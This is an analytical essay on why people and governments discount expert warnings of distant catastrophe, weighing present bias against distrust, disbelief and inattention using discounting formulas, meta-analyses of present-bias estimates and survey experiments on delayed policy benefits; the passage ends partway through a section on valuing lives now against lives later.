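# Why people discount expert warnings of distant catastrophe, and how much present bias explains

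## Kahneman's claim and what "discounting" can mean

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a national or global scale. Specialists have warned of several whose worst effects may be years or decades away, if they come at all. Psychologists have written most about climate change; other examples are pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and the public have often done less than the specialists asked, and researchers disagree about why. Some researchers attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate gains and losses compared with all later ones, so that a tax this April matters more to people than a disaster in thirty years. Other explanations don't depend on delay. People may doubt the experts, find the danger hard to picture, think the remedy useless, or expect others not to pay their share.

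*The tragedy of cognition* (Johnson and Levin, 2009), an article on climate inaction, includes US survey figures that show the gap between knowing about a threat and worrying about it. Over 90 per cent of Americans had heard of global warming, and strong majorities supported policies against it, but only around a third found the issue personally concerning. In polls from the turn of the millennium, global warming ranked 12th out of 13 environmental problems. So ignorance of the warning can't be the main problem, at least in this case.

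### The quotation and the interview

The bluntest version of the time explanation is attributed to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his work on biases in decision-making. The source is *Quote 24*, a web page in a numbered series posted by the Intergenerational Foundation, a British campaign group. The page quotes Kahneman as saying that our brains "have just not evolved to deal with threats" whose effects fall in "what, for us, counts as the remote future", and that we "respond to them by ignoring them".

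The page gives no date or source for the quotation. The Intergenerational Foundation's full list credits an Al Gore quotation to one of his books but gives no source for Kahneman's. The Foundation's *Quote 21* (2011) is dated 4 October 2011, so Kahneman's, number 24, was probably posted after that, but this doesn't show when he made the remark. Web searches for the wording found only the Foundation's own pages, and no interview, lecture or book containing it. Kahneman may well have said it, but without a context or an experiment to support it, the quotation is only evidence of an eminent psychologist's opinion.

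A better documented statement comes from George Marshall, a British climate campaigner who interviewed Kahneman for his 2014 book *Don't Even Think About It*. According to Gilchrist's (2017) chapter summaries of the book, Kahneman was "extremely skeptical" that people could cope with climate change. He said the issue had to become emotional, immediate and salient to mobilise them, and that a "distant, abstract, and disputed" threat lacks the necessary qualities. In a New Scientist article about the interview, reposted by Newscana as *Understand faulty thinking to tackle climate change*, Marshall reports that Kahneman saw climate change as a perfect trigger for loss aversion, people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, because tackling it requires sacrifices now to avoid uncertain losses much later.

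That is a list of causes, and delay is one of them. "Distant" may mean far away in time or place. "Abstract" concerns how easily a person can picture the harm. "Disputed" and "uncertain" concern whether the harm will happen. The sacrifice is what people must give up to prevent the harm, and loss aversion would make that sacrifice loom large even if the disaster were due next month. Marshall adds another cause in a Guardian article, part of which GliderGuider (2014) copied to a web forum in *Why our brains are wired to ignore climate change*. He writes that the sacrifices are personal while the losses are collective, but he gives first place to the lack of an enemy to blame.

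Marshall had doubts about Kahneman's pessimism too. He argues in the New Scientist piece that if cost and uncertainty were universal barriers, it would be hard to explain the 15 per cent of people who fully accept the threat and are willing to make personal sacrifices over it. Small probabilities don't always stop people from acting, since Dick Cheney, a climate sceptic, was ready to treat a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction as a certainty. Marshall is also suspicious of how the choice is framed. The economist Nicholas Stern offered a choice between spending 1 per cent of annual income now and risking the loss of 20 per cent of it in 50 years' time, and Marshall points out that this is nearly the wording Kahneman had used in his experiments on loss aversion two decades before. Policy-makers offered the choice in those terms may gamble on the future partly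 because of the wording.

### Gilbert's four features

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, had already given a fuller evolutionary account. An editor at the Los Angeles Times asked him why people weren't "freaking out" over global warming. The editor ruled out indifference to the future, since people quit smoking and save for retirement. Gilbert reprinted his reply in "It's The End Of The World As We Know It" (2006), a blog post on the website of his publisher, Random House. He argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

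In shorthand, the four are that alarming threats are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous (the adjectives are not in the essay). People are obsessed with what others are doing, so they worry more about anthrax, which kills almost no one in a year, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000. They act when something disgusts or insults them, but no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry. They duck a baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to prepare for dangers not yet in sight is new in evolutionary terms and still "in beta testing". They also miss slow change. A refrigerator's hum could rise to a soprano's pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing.

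Of Gilbert's four features, only imminence is about delay. Slow onset is a different property, since a gradual change may already be well under way. His best example counts against delay as the main explanation, because influenza kills people every year and still frightens them less than anthrax does. He also grants that people have some capacity to act on future threats, without which there would be no dental floss or retirement accounts. His claim that this capacity is weak is much more modest than the sentence credited to Kahneman. He does not describe a test of his explanation, which would be unusual in a newspaper essay. A researcher would have to vary one feature while holding the other three fixed.

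### An evolved incapacity, or a plausible story

Johnson and Levin devote an article to the evolutionary argument. They write that human senses and mental processing evolved to deal with real threats in the immediate environment, and that habits of judgement that helped people survive in the Pleistocene now lead to errors in large technological societies. They sort the obstacles into four layers: sensory, psychological, organisational and political. Delay contributes to several of these obstacles. The lag between an action and its effects deprives people of sensory feedback, and in politics a threat that is "at least four years away" takes lower priority than nearer concerns.

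Yet delay gets surprisingly little attention in the article's discussion of psychological biases. Johnson and Levin state early on that discounting plays a "huge role", but the preference for immediate rewards isn't among the five biases they choose to examine. None of the five requires the harm to be far off. They are overconfidence about one's own safety, bending unwelcome information to fit existing beliefs, blaming other people's conduct on their character and one's own on circumstances, taking risks when every option looks like a loss, and favouring one's own group.

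The risk-taking item comes from prospect theory, the account of choice under uncertainty that Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky. The theory predicts that someone choosing between a certain loss now and a possible disaster later will gamble on doing nothing, because people take more risks when every option looks like a loss. But Johnson and Levin also cite a study which argued that Bill Clinton saw himself as facing losses and therefore took the risk of pursuing the Kyoto protocol. Unless an investigator establishes beforehand which option the person regards as the gamble, the theory can explain either action or inaction.

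Some of the evidence in the article concerns direct experience of danger. One study found that Californians' illusions about earthquake risk shrank after they had lived through an earthquake. Yechiel Klar and colleagues, who studied Israelis living under the threat of terrorist attacks, found that optimism faded or vanished once people's own group was the target of a continuing calamity. Both findings are consistent with a brain built for direct experience, but also with ordinary learning, since living through an earthquake gives people evidence about earthquake risk. Neither study compares a near danger with a distant one of the same probability, which would be necessary to test the claim about the remote future.

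To show that people tend to discount distant harms, a study must at least find an effect of delay alone. The same harm, equally likely and equally vivid, with the same remedy at the same price, should draw a weaker response when it is further off. If people are unable to respond to distant harms, their response should fall to nearly nothing at long delays and stay there even when they trust the source and believe the remedy works. The pattern should also appear across societies and political camps. Johnson and Levin report survey work by Anthony Leiserowitz in which Americans who saw little or no danger in climate change were mostly conservative, white, male and distrustful of institutions, while the most alarmed were liberal. A limit shared by the whole species would not by itself divide people by party. Johnson and Levin answer that common biases can push even divergent views in the same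 direction, which is fair, but this supports a tendency rather than an inability.

Calling present bias "evolved" is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The bias could come from natural selection, from upbringing or from living among institutions that break their promises, and a study of adults in one country can't distinguish these causes. Evidence from children, very different societies and perhaps other primates would help, especially if the evolutionary account had predicted the pattern in advance. Guesses about prehistory help less. In a typical example, the journalist Dan Gardner writes in *Why don't we care more about climate change* that our ancestors did look ahead, but only by days, hours, minutes and seconds. That may be right, but we have no Stone Age records of people's plans to check it against.

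Johnson and Levin acknowledge that many people invest for the long term in savings, education and property, and suggest that this is because those are more positive events. That doesn't explain the examples Gilbert and his editor raised, flossing and giving up cigarettes, which are precautions against harm, some of it decades away.

Public inaction is poor evidence for any of these accounts. The strength of evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is close to one, because one would expect weak climate policy if evolution had left people blind to the remote future, but also if they distrusted scientists or thought treaties hopeless.

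### Three meanings of one word

Part of the confusion comes from the verb "discount", which writers on this subject use for at least three different things.

A person can discount a credence by holding a lower probability than the expert stated. If climatologists put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent and a listener puts it at 2, the listener has discounted their credence, regardless of when the disaster is due. A person can instead accept the 10 per cent but discount the delayed outcome, giving the harm less weight because it comes later. A person can also do neither, and agree with the warning but never think about it again.

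Johnson and Levin use "discounting" in all three senses within a few pages. They write that overconfident people "discount the need for change" because they underrate their own risk. They also use "discounting bias" to mean a preference for immediate over long-term rewards, and describe people under cognitive dissonance as "discounting uncomfortable information" by keeping it out of their thoughts. The New Zealand business group Pure Advantage merges two of these meanings. Citing Kahneman, it lists optimism bias among "time-preference biases", with the example of smokers who think themselves less likely than other smokers to get lung cancer. Those smokers are misjudging a probability, which they could do without being impatient.

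"Remote" and "distant" are also ambiguous. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* uses "remote" to mean improbable, and accepts that ignoring a global risk makes sense when good evidence shows it is improbable or when prevention would be absurdly expensive. *Improving Public Engagement With Climate Change*, by van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz, states that most people see climate change as psychologically distant, meaning distant in space, time and social relation together. Whether most people see it that way is contested.

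Read literally, the sentence attributed to Kahneman, in which brains *ignore* remote threats, belongs under failure to attend or act. Ignoring a threat differs from giving it a low weight, and the difference can be tested. Someone who gives a harm in 2060 one-tenth of its full weight will still respond if the harm is large enough, whereas someone who ignores it won't respond however large it is, but may respond as soon as somebody asks about it. Marshall noticed something similar. He writes in the New Scientist article that most people agree climate change is a serious threat if asked, but don't bring it up unprompted.

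### A simple model

A single inequality helps to keep the explanations apart. Suppose that a person is attending to a danger and is deciding whether to pay for something that would reduce it. The person pays if

w(T) × q × r × L > C

Here L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the immediate cost of prevention. The weight the person gives to a harm T years away is w(T), where 1 means that it counts as much as a harm today. The credence q is the probability the person assigns to the disaster after hearing the experts, and r is the share of the risk that the person believes the action would remove.

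Two of the numbers come from Stern's choice, as Marshall reports it: C is 1 per cent of a year's income, and L is 20 per cent of a year's income, 50 years on. This compares one year's cost with one year's loss, which is cruder than anything Stern did. The other three values are invented: w(50) is 0.3, q is 0.8 and r is 0.5. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 20, or 2.4, which is more than C's value of 1, so the person pays.

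If the person were four times as impatient, w(50) would fall to 0.075 and the left side to 0.6. Because that is less than 1, the person would refuse. Cutting q to 0.2 or r to 0.125 instead would also give 0.6, so an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it comes from impatience, disbelief, or despair about the remedy. Smaller reductions can also combine to produce a refusal. Lowering all three terms by 30 per cent brings the left side to about 0.8, although the person would still pay if only one term fell by that much.

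| Explanation | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Present bias; caring less about an outcome only because it is later | Lowers w(T) |
| Distrust of experts, or a considered judgement that they are wrong | Lowers q |
| Availability: judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Lowers q for dangers without familiar examples; may also stop people attending |
| Doubt that the remedy works | Lowers r |
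| Expectation that others won't pay | Lowers r for someone who would act alone; may make C feel unfair |
| Little concern for strangers or future people | Lowers L as the person counts it |
| Loss aversion | Raises C as the person feels it |
| No villain, no outrage, slow onset | Stops people attending, so that they never make the comparison |

A few of these placements are open to argument. The psychologist Joseph Kable, in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, treats climate inaction as two problems: "temporal myopia", which belongs in w(T), and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country reasons that its own effort won't make much difference. The prisoner's dilemma belongs mostly in r, and a perfectly patient population would still face it. Concern for posterity is harder to place. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), Seth Baum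 of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, observes that many people are not motivated to help the far future and care only about the near future, or only about themselves and their communities. Caring only about the near future gives a low w(T). Caring only about one's own community shrinks L, and would shrink it equally for a disaster that struck foreigners today. People alive in 2300 are both distant in time and strangers, so indifference to them doesn't show whether the cause is a low w(T) or a small L.

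The model also treats its terms as independent, but they may not be. Someone who dreads the cost of prevention has a motive to doubt the danger. Marshall thinks this happens with climate change. In a passage that Gilchrist quotes, he says that those who deny it "have chosen to believe that there is no problem," rather than choosing consumption now over disaster later. If he is right, they refuse to pay because a high C has lowered their q, not because their w(T) is low.

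## What present bias predicts about dangers decades away

In the inequality above, w(T) is the weight a person gives to a harm T years away, and the value of 0.3 for a harm in 50 years was invented. Economists and psychologists have formulas for this weight. All of them give less weight to later outcomes, but they differ a good deal in the weight they give to the very distant outcomes that matter here.

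### Formulas for the weight of a delayed harm

Economists' standard formula is exponential discounting, which usually goes back in their accounts to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson:

w(T) = δ^T

The discount factor δ is the weight people give an outcome one year away, relative to the same outcome today. If δ is 0.97, a harm next year counts for 97 per cent of the same harm today, a harm in two years counts for 94 per cent, and each further year takes off another 3 per cent of what remains. People who discount this way never change their minds just because time has passed, since their trade-off between two dates depends only on the gap between them.

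Real people do seem to change their minds. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine someone who must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, they suggest, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but when 1 April comes most people would put the work off. (This is an appeal to common experience and they don't report an experiment.) To describe such reversals they use the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which David Laibson had applied to saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997):

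w(0) = 1, and w(T) = β × δ^T at any later date

The extra factor β is present bias. On 1 February both dates lie in the future, so β shrinks both amounts of work equally and seven hours still beats eight. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 8β. With β at 0.75 they feel like six hours, and the person waits. With β at 0.94 they feel like seven and a half, and the person gets on with it. (Two weeks of δ make almost no difference.)

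Psychologists who studied how animals respond to delay preferred a third formula, the hyperbolic one:

w(T) = 1/(1 + kT)

Here k sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight falls steeply at first, then more slowly. The table compares the formulas with δ at 0.97 and k at 0.05, chosen so that the exponential and hyperbolic weights are about equal at 30 years.

| Delay | Exponential | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75 | Hyperbolic |
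|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 years | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 30 years | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50 years | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Every entry in the quasi-hyperbolic column is three-quarters of the exponential entry beside it. A danger in 50 years weighs about 25 per cent as much as one in 5 years in both columns, because β appears in both weights and cancels, so the difference comes entirely from δ. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point when they write that, apart from the extra weight on now, a present-biased person "weighs all future moments equally".

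So present bias fits poorly with the claim credited to Kahneman, which was about the remote future. It would make people neglect a flood next year and a flood in 2080 by the same proportion. If people neglect the later flood more, they are discounting at a steady rate, or something other than delay is affecting them. Hyperbolic discounting fits even worse at very long delays. If a hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter care equally about a harm in 30 years, the hyperbolic discounter will care over three times as much as the other about a harm in 100 years.

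### How strong present bias is

The fullest estimate of β comes from Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), who pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they estimated β at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish the results that theory leads them to expect. For rewards other than money, they estimated β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias for effort, such as tedious tasks done now or later, was stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards such as consumption.

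These estimates differ from those in an earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), which covered 62 papers and found averages of 0.82 for money, or 0.87 after correction, and 0.66 for other rewards. It also reported that estimates for money were drifting towards 1, which means no present bias. The average for non-monetary rewards was much less certain than the one for money because it rested on only 13 estimates.

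Present bias is hard to measure with money because the formulas describe when people enjoy or suffer something, and someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today. A person who is strongly present-biased about eating cake could still be patient about receiving money. This is probably why the two figures differ so much, and why many researchers now trust experiments on effort or consumption more.

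Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found even less present bias. They collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same experimental method, in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. About 77 per cent of the estimates were below 1, indicating present bias. But when they gave precise estimates more weight, the average was between 0.976 and 0.994 for money, depending on the statistical model, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. After correcting for selective reporting, which they judged to be modest, they put money close to 1 and effort at 0.90 to 0.93. Using one correction method, they found no clear bias even for effort (0.993).

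Their working paper also shows that these experiments use short delays. Among the studies that yielded estimates, the median for the longest delay tested was 56 days, though one extreme case went out to 20 years. The "present" in present bias may be very brief. Imai and colleagues found stronger bias when participants got the immediate payment before leaving the experiment than when they got it later that day, and they cite work by Ned Augenblick in which a few hours' delay removed much of the bias.

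The people in these studies weren't deciding whether to pay for protection against a catastrophe, so applying the results here requires some extrapolation. Prevention requires a sacrifice now, and the form of that sacrifice probably determines which β applies. A tax is a loss of money, which suggests a β near 0.94, but giving up flights or a warm house is a loss of consumption, for which 0.75 may be closer.

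### Present bias against steady discounting and disbelief

Suppose a person is choosing between paying for prevention today and never paying. Each cause below multiplies the value of prevention by some factor, and we can compare these factors.

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Present bias, β for money | 0.94 at any delay |
| Present bias, β for other rewards | 0.75 at any delay |
| Steady discounting at δ = 0.97, harm in 30 years | 0.40 |
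| Steady discounting at δ = 0.97, harm in 100 years | 0.05 |
| Credence falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent | 0.10 |

Present bias has the smallest effect of the factors compared here. At δ = 0.97, a β of 0.75 reduces the weight people give a disaster as much as delaying it by nine and a half years would, and a β of 0.938 as much as a two-year delay. Lowering an expert's probability estimate from 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent would have the same effect as the β of 0.75, and few surveys could detect a disagreement that small. A tenfold fall in credence reduces the weight as much as 76 years of steady discounting. The tenfold figure is only an example, and whether people mark down expert warnings that heavily, and why, are questions about trust and evidence.

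The earlier example with Stern's figures gives a similar result. With w(50) at the exponential value of 0.22 and the other numbers unchanged, the weighted loss is 1.74, more than the cost of 1. Multiplying by a β of 0.75 lowers the loss to 1.31, and the person still pays. Cutting the credence to a tenth of its original value instead lowers the loss to 0.17, which is less than the cost.

The parts of this comparison that involve δ depend on a number nobody knows well. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled experiments and found a mean discount rate of 33 per cent a year after correcting for publication bias. At that rate a harm in 30 years would keep about one five-thousandth of its weight, which would explain why people neglect distant disasters. But people that impatient about everything would hardly save for retirement. Macroeconomists typically use about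 5 per cent a year, at which a harm in 30 years keeps 23 per cent of its weight. It would be unwise to take a rate that comes mainly from choices about much shorter delays and compound it over three decades. The 0.97 used here for δ is a moderate assumption, not a measurement.

### The strongest case for present bias: putting it off

So far the person has had to choose between acting now and never acting. Usually they can also act next year. A small present bias can then do much more damage, because the burden of prevention seems smaller when it isn't immediate.

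Suppose that prevention costs C, once, and averts an expected loss of b every year from the following year onwards. Acting now is worth

−C + β(δb + δ²b + δ³b + …)

and acting next year is worth

−βδC + β(δ²b + δ³b + …)

The two streams of benefits are the same except for the first year's b, which waiting forfeits. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves βδb − C(1 − βδ). So acting now beats waiting a year only if

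b > C(1 − βδ)/(βδ)

With δ at 0.97 and no present bias, b has to exceed about 3 per cent of C. That threshold rises to 10 per cent with β at 0.938 and to 37 per cent with β at 0.75. The larger present bias makes it twelve times as high as with no present bias, though the same bias reduced the value of prevention by only a quarter in the now-or-never choice.

Suppose a flood defence costs $1,000 and averts an expected loss of $100 a year. Someone with a β of 0.75 values acting now at $1,425 more than doing nothing, so she is sure the defence is worth building. But she values acting next year at $1,625, so she waits. Next year she faces the same figures and waits again.

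Whether she ever builds it depends on whether she expects her present bias to continue. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to have no present bias in future, and sophisticated if they foresee it exactly. A naive person thinks each year that she will act the next year, so she may never act. A sophisticated person knows that she will be tempted to delay again. In the flood example, she would rather wait up to five years than act now, but would not wait six, so she will act by the fifth year if she sees that she would otherwise wait longer.

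O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, analyse the same set-up, with a single cost and benefits in every later period, but add people who know they have a present bias and underestimate it. They show that, however slight the underestimate, there is some task the person will put off for ever.

They also show that having more options can make procrastination worse. A person who would have built a cheap defence straight away may see plans for a better, more expensive one, decide to build that next year instead, and end up with neither. People can similarly delay longer over important goals than trivial ones, because important goals inspire ambitious plans that take a lot of money or effort at the start. This happens only when present bias, naivety and a choice of options are all present. If any of the three is missing, raising the benefits makes action more likely. Some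 governments have passed over a modest measure while they planned a grand one, but a model of one person's self-control doesn't show that this was the reason.

The one-year period in the calculation is a simplification that affects the result. If the person can put the task off by a day, and feels as present only what happens today, then waiting saves her a quarter of C in felt cost and forfeits only a day's benefit. A naive person with a β of 0.75 would then act only if that day's benefit were worth at least a third of C. Endless delay therefore becomes much easier to produce in the model, probably too easy, since people do eventually go to the dentist. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard infinite delay as an artefact of their simple model. In practice, deadlines prevent it, and so does learning, once someone has broken the same resolution often enough to stop believing it. They suspect that people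 learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson to other tasks.

The argument applies to distant dangers only if each year of delay does some harm, as it does with greenhouse gases that accumulate. The flood defence meets this condition because its benefits start next year. But if a disaster is due in 2060 and a remedy would work equally well whenever people adopted it before then, waiting a year loses nothing, and even a perfectly consistent person with δ below 1 would wait. Suppose a year's delay adds a harm h that arrives T years from now. Acting now then beats waiting if βδ^T × h exceeds C(1 − βδ). At T = 30, h must be about 7 per cent of C with no present bias and about 91 per cent with β at 0.75. Both figures are higher than before because the harm is further off, but the second is still twelve times the first, and present bias raises the required harm by the same multiple at every distance.

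Repeated postponement could therefore explain far more inaction than one would expect from the β measured in experiments. But it would explain inaction on a pandemic next year just as well as inaction on a disaster in 2100.

### Promises to pay later

Postponement of this kind leaves a trace that disbelief doesn't. If the person decides today about a payment that falls due next year, both the cost and the benefits lie in the future, and β multiplies everything. The whole plan is worth

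β(−δC + δ²b + δ³b + …)

and this is positive when b exceeds C(1 − δ)/δ. β has dropped out. Someone with severe present bias should be as willing as anyone else to sign up today for a cost that starts next year.

If the flood defence averts only $35 a year, delay changes the decision of a person with a β of 0.75. She values building it today at $151 less than doing nothing, so she refuses. But she values committing today to build it next year at $96 more than doing nothing, so she accepts. A person with no present bias who thinks the danger is a tenth as likely, so that b is $3.50, refuses both offers, as does someone who thinks the defence won't work. Delaying the whole plan by a year doesn't change a steadily impatient person's decision either, because δ shrinks the costs and benefits by the same proportion.

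The commitment has to be binding, or the person will face the same temptation next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only people who foresee their own weakness will seek such a commitment. Their examples include Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics. Laibson's example is an asset whose owner must start selling it one period before getting the money, and so can't spend the money on impulse. Naive people would also accept a binding promise, since they expect to keep it, but they wouldn't pay extra for it.

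Present bias predicts that many people who refuse to pay for prevention now will agree to a law that makes them pay later. This prediction helps distinguish present bias from disbelief, but people may also favour a later start because they expect to be richer, want time to prepare, or suspect that a future government will repeal the law. Surveys that vary a policy's start date have to account for these other reasons.

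### Uncertain survival as a reason to discount

Discounting the future can be reasonable. People who might not live to collect a reward have good reason to value it less, and this includes the benefit of preventing a disaster. If the chance of losing a reward each year (the hazard rate) is known and constant, the reward's expected value falls exponentially with delay, as in Samuelson's formula.

In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that when the hazard rate is unknown, a person's effective discount rate falls with the delay, because a reward that survives for a long time was probably never in much danger. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of losing a reward is either 1 per cent or 9 per cent, with equal probability. The average chance of loss over the next year is 5 per cent. Over a century, the average chance of survival is about 18 per cent,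 nearly all of it from the 1 per cent case. A constant risk of 5 per cent a year would leave a 0.6 per cent chance of survival.

The hyperbolic formula comes out exactly if the person's uncertainty about the hazard rate λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Each possible rate gives a survival chance of e^(−λT), and averaging over the distribution gives

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λT) dλ = 1/(1 + kT)

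where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. A person with no self-control problem at all could therefore discount hyperbolically.

Sozou's argument can justify a declining discount rate when someone makes a plan, but it can't justify the later reversal over the April work. If the reward is still there when the earlier of the two dates arrives, the person has learned only that it survived until then. The original plan already took that into account, so a consistent person would stick to it.

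Doubt about promises may have a similar effect. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat a lack of credibility as decay in the expected payoff, which adds to pure time preference and also produces a discount rate that falls with the waiting time. In experiments, participants who suspect that the researcher will never send the later payment could appear impatient. Many researchers therefore give participants a business card and tell them to get in touch if the money doesn't arrive. Imai and colleagues think the problem is minor. In some of their comparisons, studies that took such precautions found more present bias, not less as one would expect if mistrust were causing it, though the result depended on which other study features they controlled for.

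In the inequality, the credence q already includes the chance that the disaster never happens, so lowering w(T) for it too would count it twice. The chance of dying before the disaster isn't in q, so it belongs in w(T), at least for people who care only about their own lives.

Human extinction complicates this. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model two risks, an annual chance m that an individual dies and an annual chance M that everyone does, and leave out all other reasons for discounting. A selfish person doesn't care which risk kills them, so their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). In a population of constant size, an altruist who values their descendants as much as themselves has a discount factor of 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. With invented figures of 2 per cent for m and 1 per cent for M, the selfish person gives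 an outcome in 30 years a weight of 0.40 and the altruist gives it 0.74.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. The one exception they allow is when people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, will reduce the risk.

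The exception is broader than they suggest. If every year of human survival is worth the same, the model gives humanity an expected future of 1/M years, where M is the annual risk of extinction. At a risk of 1 per cent that is 100 years, and lowering the risk to 0.5 per cent adds another 100. At a risk of 2 per cent the expected future is 50 years, and the same half-point reduction adds only 17. This is the paradox, and the arithmetic is correct. But if a remedy would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent from any starting level, someone who believes the risk is 2 per cent would expect it to add 150 years, compared with 100 for someone who believes the risk is 1 per cent. A higher estimate of extinction risk therefore weakens the case for a remedy that lowers the risk by a fixed amount, but strengthens the case for one that removes most of it.

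Growiec and Prettner also write that politicians currently behave as if M were about zero. If so, the paper's mechanism can't explain why governments neglect extinction risk now, because a risk that people take to be zero doesn't make them impatient.

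## How delay changes support for policies and concern for future people

Most experiments on present bias asked people to choose between small sums of money paid a few weeks apart. To test a claim about the remote future, researchers need delays of decades and outcomes that matter to a whole country. Several have run surveys like this, changing only the date of a benefit or harm in the description.

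### Policies that pay off later

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) reports a British conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of the 2,405 respondents chose eight times between two imaginary policies for saving British lives. The policies differed in cost (£10 million to £500 million), area (such as healthcare or natural disaster prevention), number of lives saved (500 to 100,000) and delay before the benefit. Some respondents saw the delay as a number of years, up to 100. The others saw only whether the benefit would come within their own lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

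Barnfield tested whether people prefer quick results because they hope to be alive to see them. If that is the reason, support should drop sharply when results are delayed to around the end of a respondent's likely lifetime, and change little before or after that point. He recruited about 800 people in each of three age groups so that the same delay would fall at different points in their lives.

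Support fell with delay in all three age groups. Respondents aged 55 or over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy with a 50-year delay than one that delivered benefits within 10 years, and 32 points less likely to choose one with a 100-year delay. Support did not drop unusually sharply around the time respondents would expect to die. Among the youngest respondents, the biggest drop came between delays of 65 and 100 years, by which time nearly all of them would expect to be dead, but that interval is also long, so the table divides each drop by the number of decades it covers.

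| Age group | Delays compared | Drop in support (points) | Drop per decade | Likely end of life falls here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 and 65 years | 4 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 20–34 | 65 and 100 years | 12 | 3.4 | No |
| 35–54 | 30 and 50 years | 7 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 35–54 | 65 and 100 years | 10 | 2.9 | No |
| 55 and over | 10 and 30 years | 10 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 55 and over | 30 and 50 years | 9 | 4.5 | No |
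| 55 and over | 65 and 100 years | 8 | 2.3 | No |

Support doesn't fall unusually sharply over the intervals that contain the likely end of life. When the survey explicitly mentioned lifetimes, support fell by 8 points for benefits shortly after the respondent's death and by another 6 for benefits long after it, so people may discount benefits after their death slightly more, but there is nothing like a threshold. The pattern was much the same for parents and people without children, for left-wing and right-wing respondents, and for people who said they cared equally about everyone, near or far.

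So people's expectations of living long enough to benefit don't fully explain the pattern. Present bias can't explain it either, because β reduces the value of benefits by the same proportion at every later date. People must be discounting at some steadier rate, or trusting long-range promises less than short-range ones.

The number of lives saved affected respondents' choices more than the timing did. They much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives in the far future to one that would save 500 within their lifetime. This is good evidence that they took the distant benefit into account, but it doesn't show that they were patient. The later policy saves 200 times as many lives, so even someone who discounted at 5 per cent a year for a century would choose it. The result also depends on the range of lives saved that Barnfield chose. If the biggest policy had saved 1,000 lives, timing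 would have looked more important.

He copied much of the design from a Japanese experiment by Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald (2021), who found that support fell in a roughly straight line over delays of up to 50 years. In Finland, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) found that people preferred policies that paid off within two years to ones that took 20 to 30. The longer delay lowered support by only 3.7 percentage points, and a delay of 5 to 10 years did not detectably lower it. By comparison, a large tax increase lowered support by about 19 points.

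In the conference paper *Discounting or Ideology?*, Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro varied the deadline they gave people for acting to avoid a climate disaster. In November 2013 they recruited 801 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that many experts thought a climate tipping point was close. Some also read that action was necessary immediately, within one year or within 10 years, while a comparison group read no deadline. The deadline had no overall effect on people's willingness to cut their own emissions, or on their support for an emissions cap or a bigger climate budget.

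Political ideology affected support much more than either the deadline or a person's own impatience. Conservatives supported the cap and the budget more when the deadline was further off. This is the opposite of what discounting predicts, though a near deadline also brings the costs forward. The survey found no effect of the deadline on everyone else, but this is weak evidence that there is none. With an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.97, a harm in 10 years keeps 74 per cent of its weight, and a survey that splits 801 people into eight groups could easily miss an effect that small.

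### Lives now against lives later

None of the policies in the British experiment saved anyone immediately. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, included that option in American surveys in 1990 and 1991. They asked people to choose between two pollution programmes of equal cost, for example one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. They varied the delay and the number of future lives, then worked out how many future lives the median respondent would accept in place of one today.

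| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Weight of each future life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 25 years | 6 | 0.17 |
| 100 years | about 45 | 0.02 |

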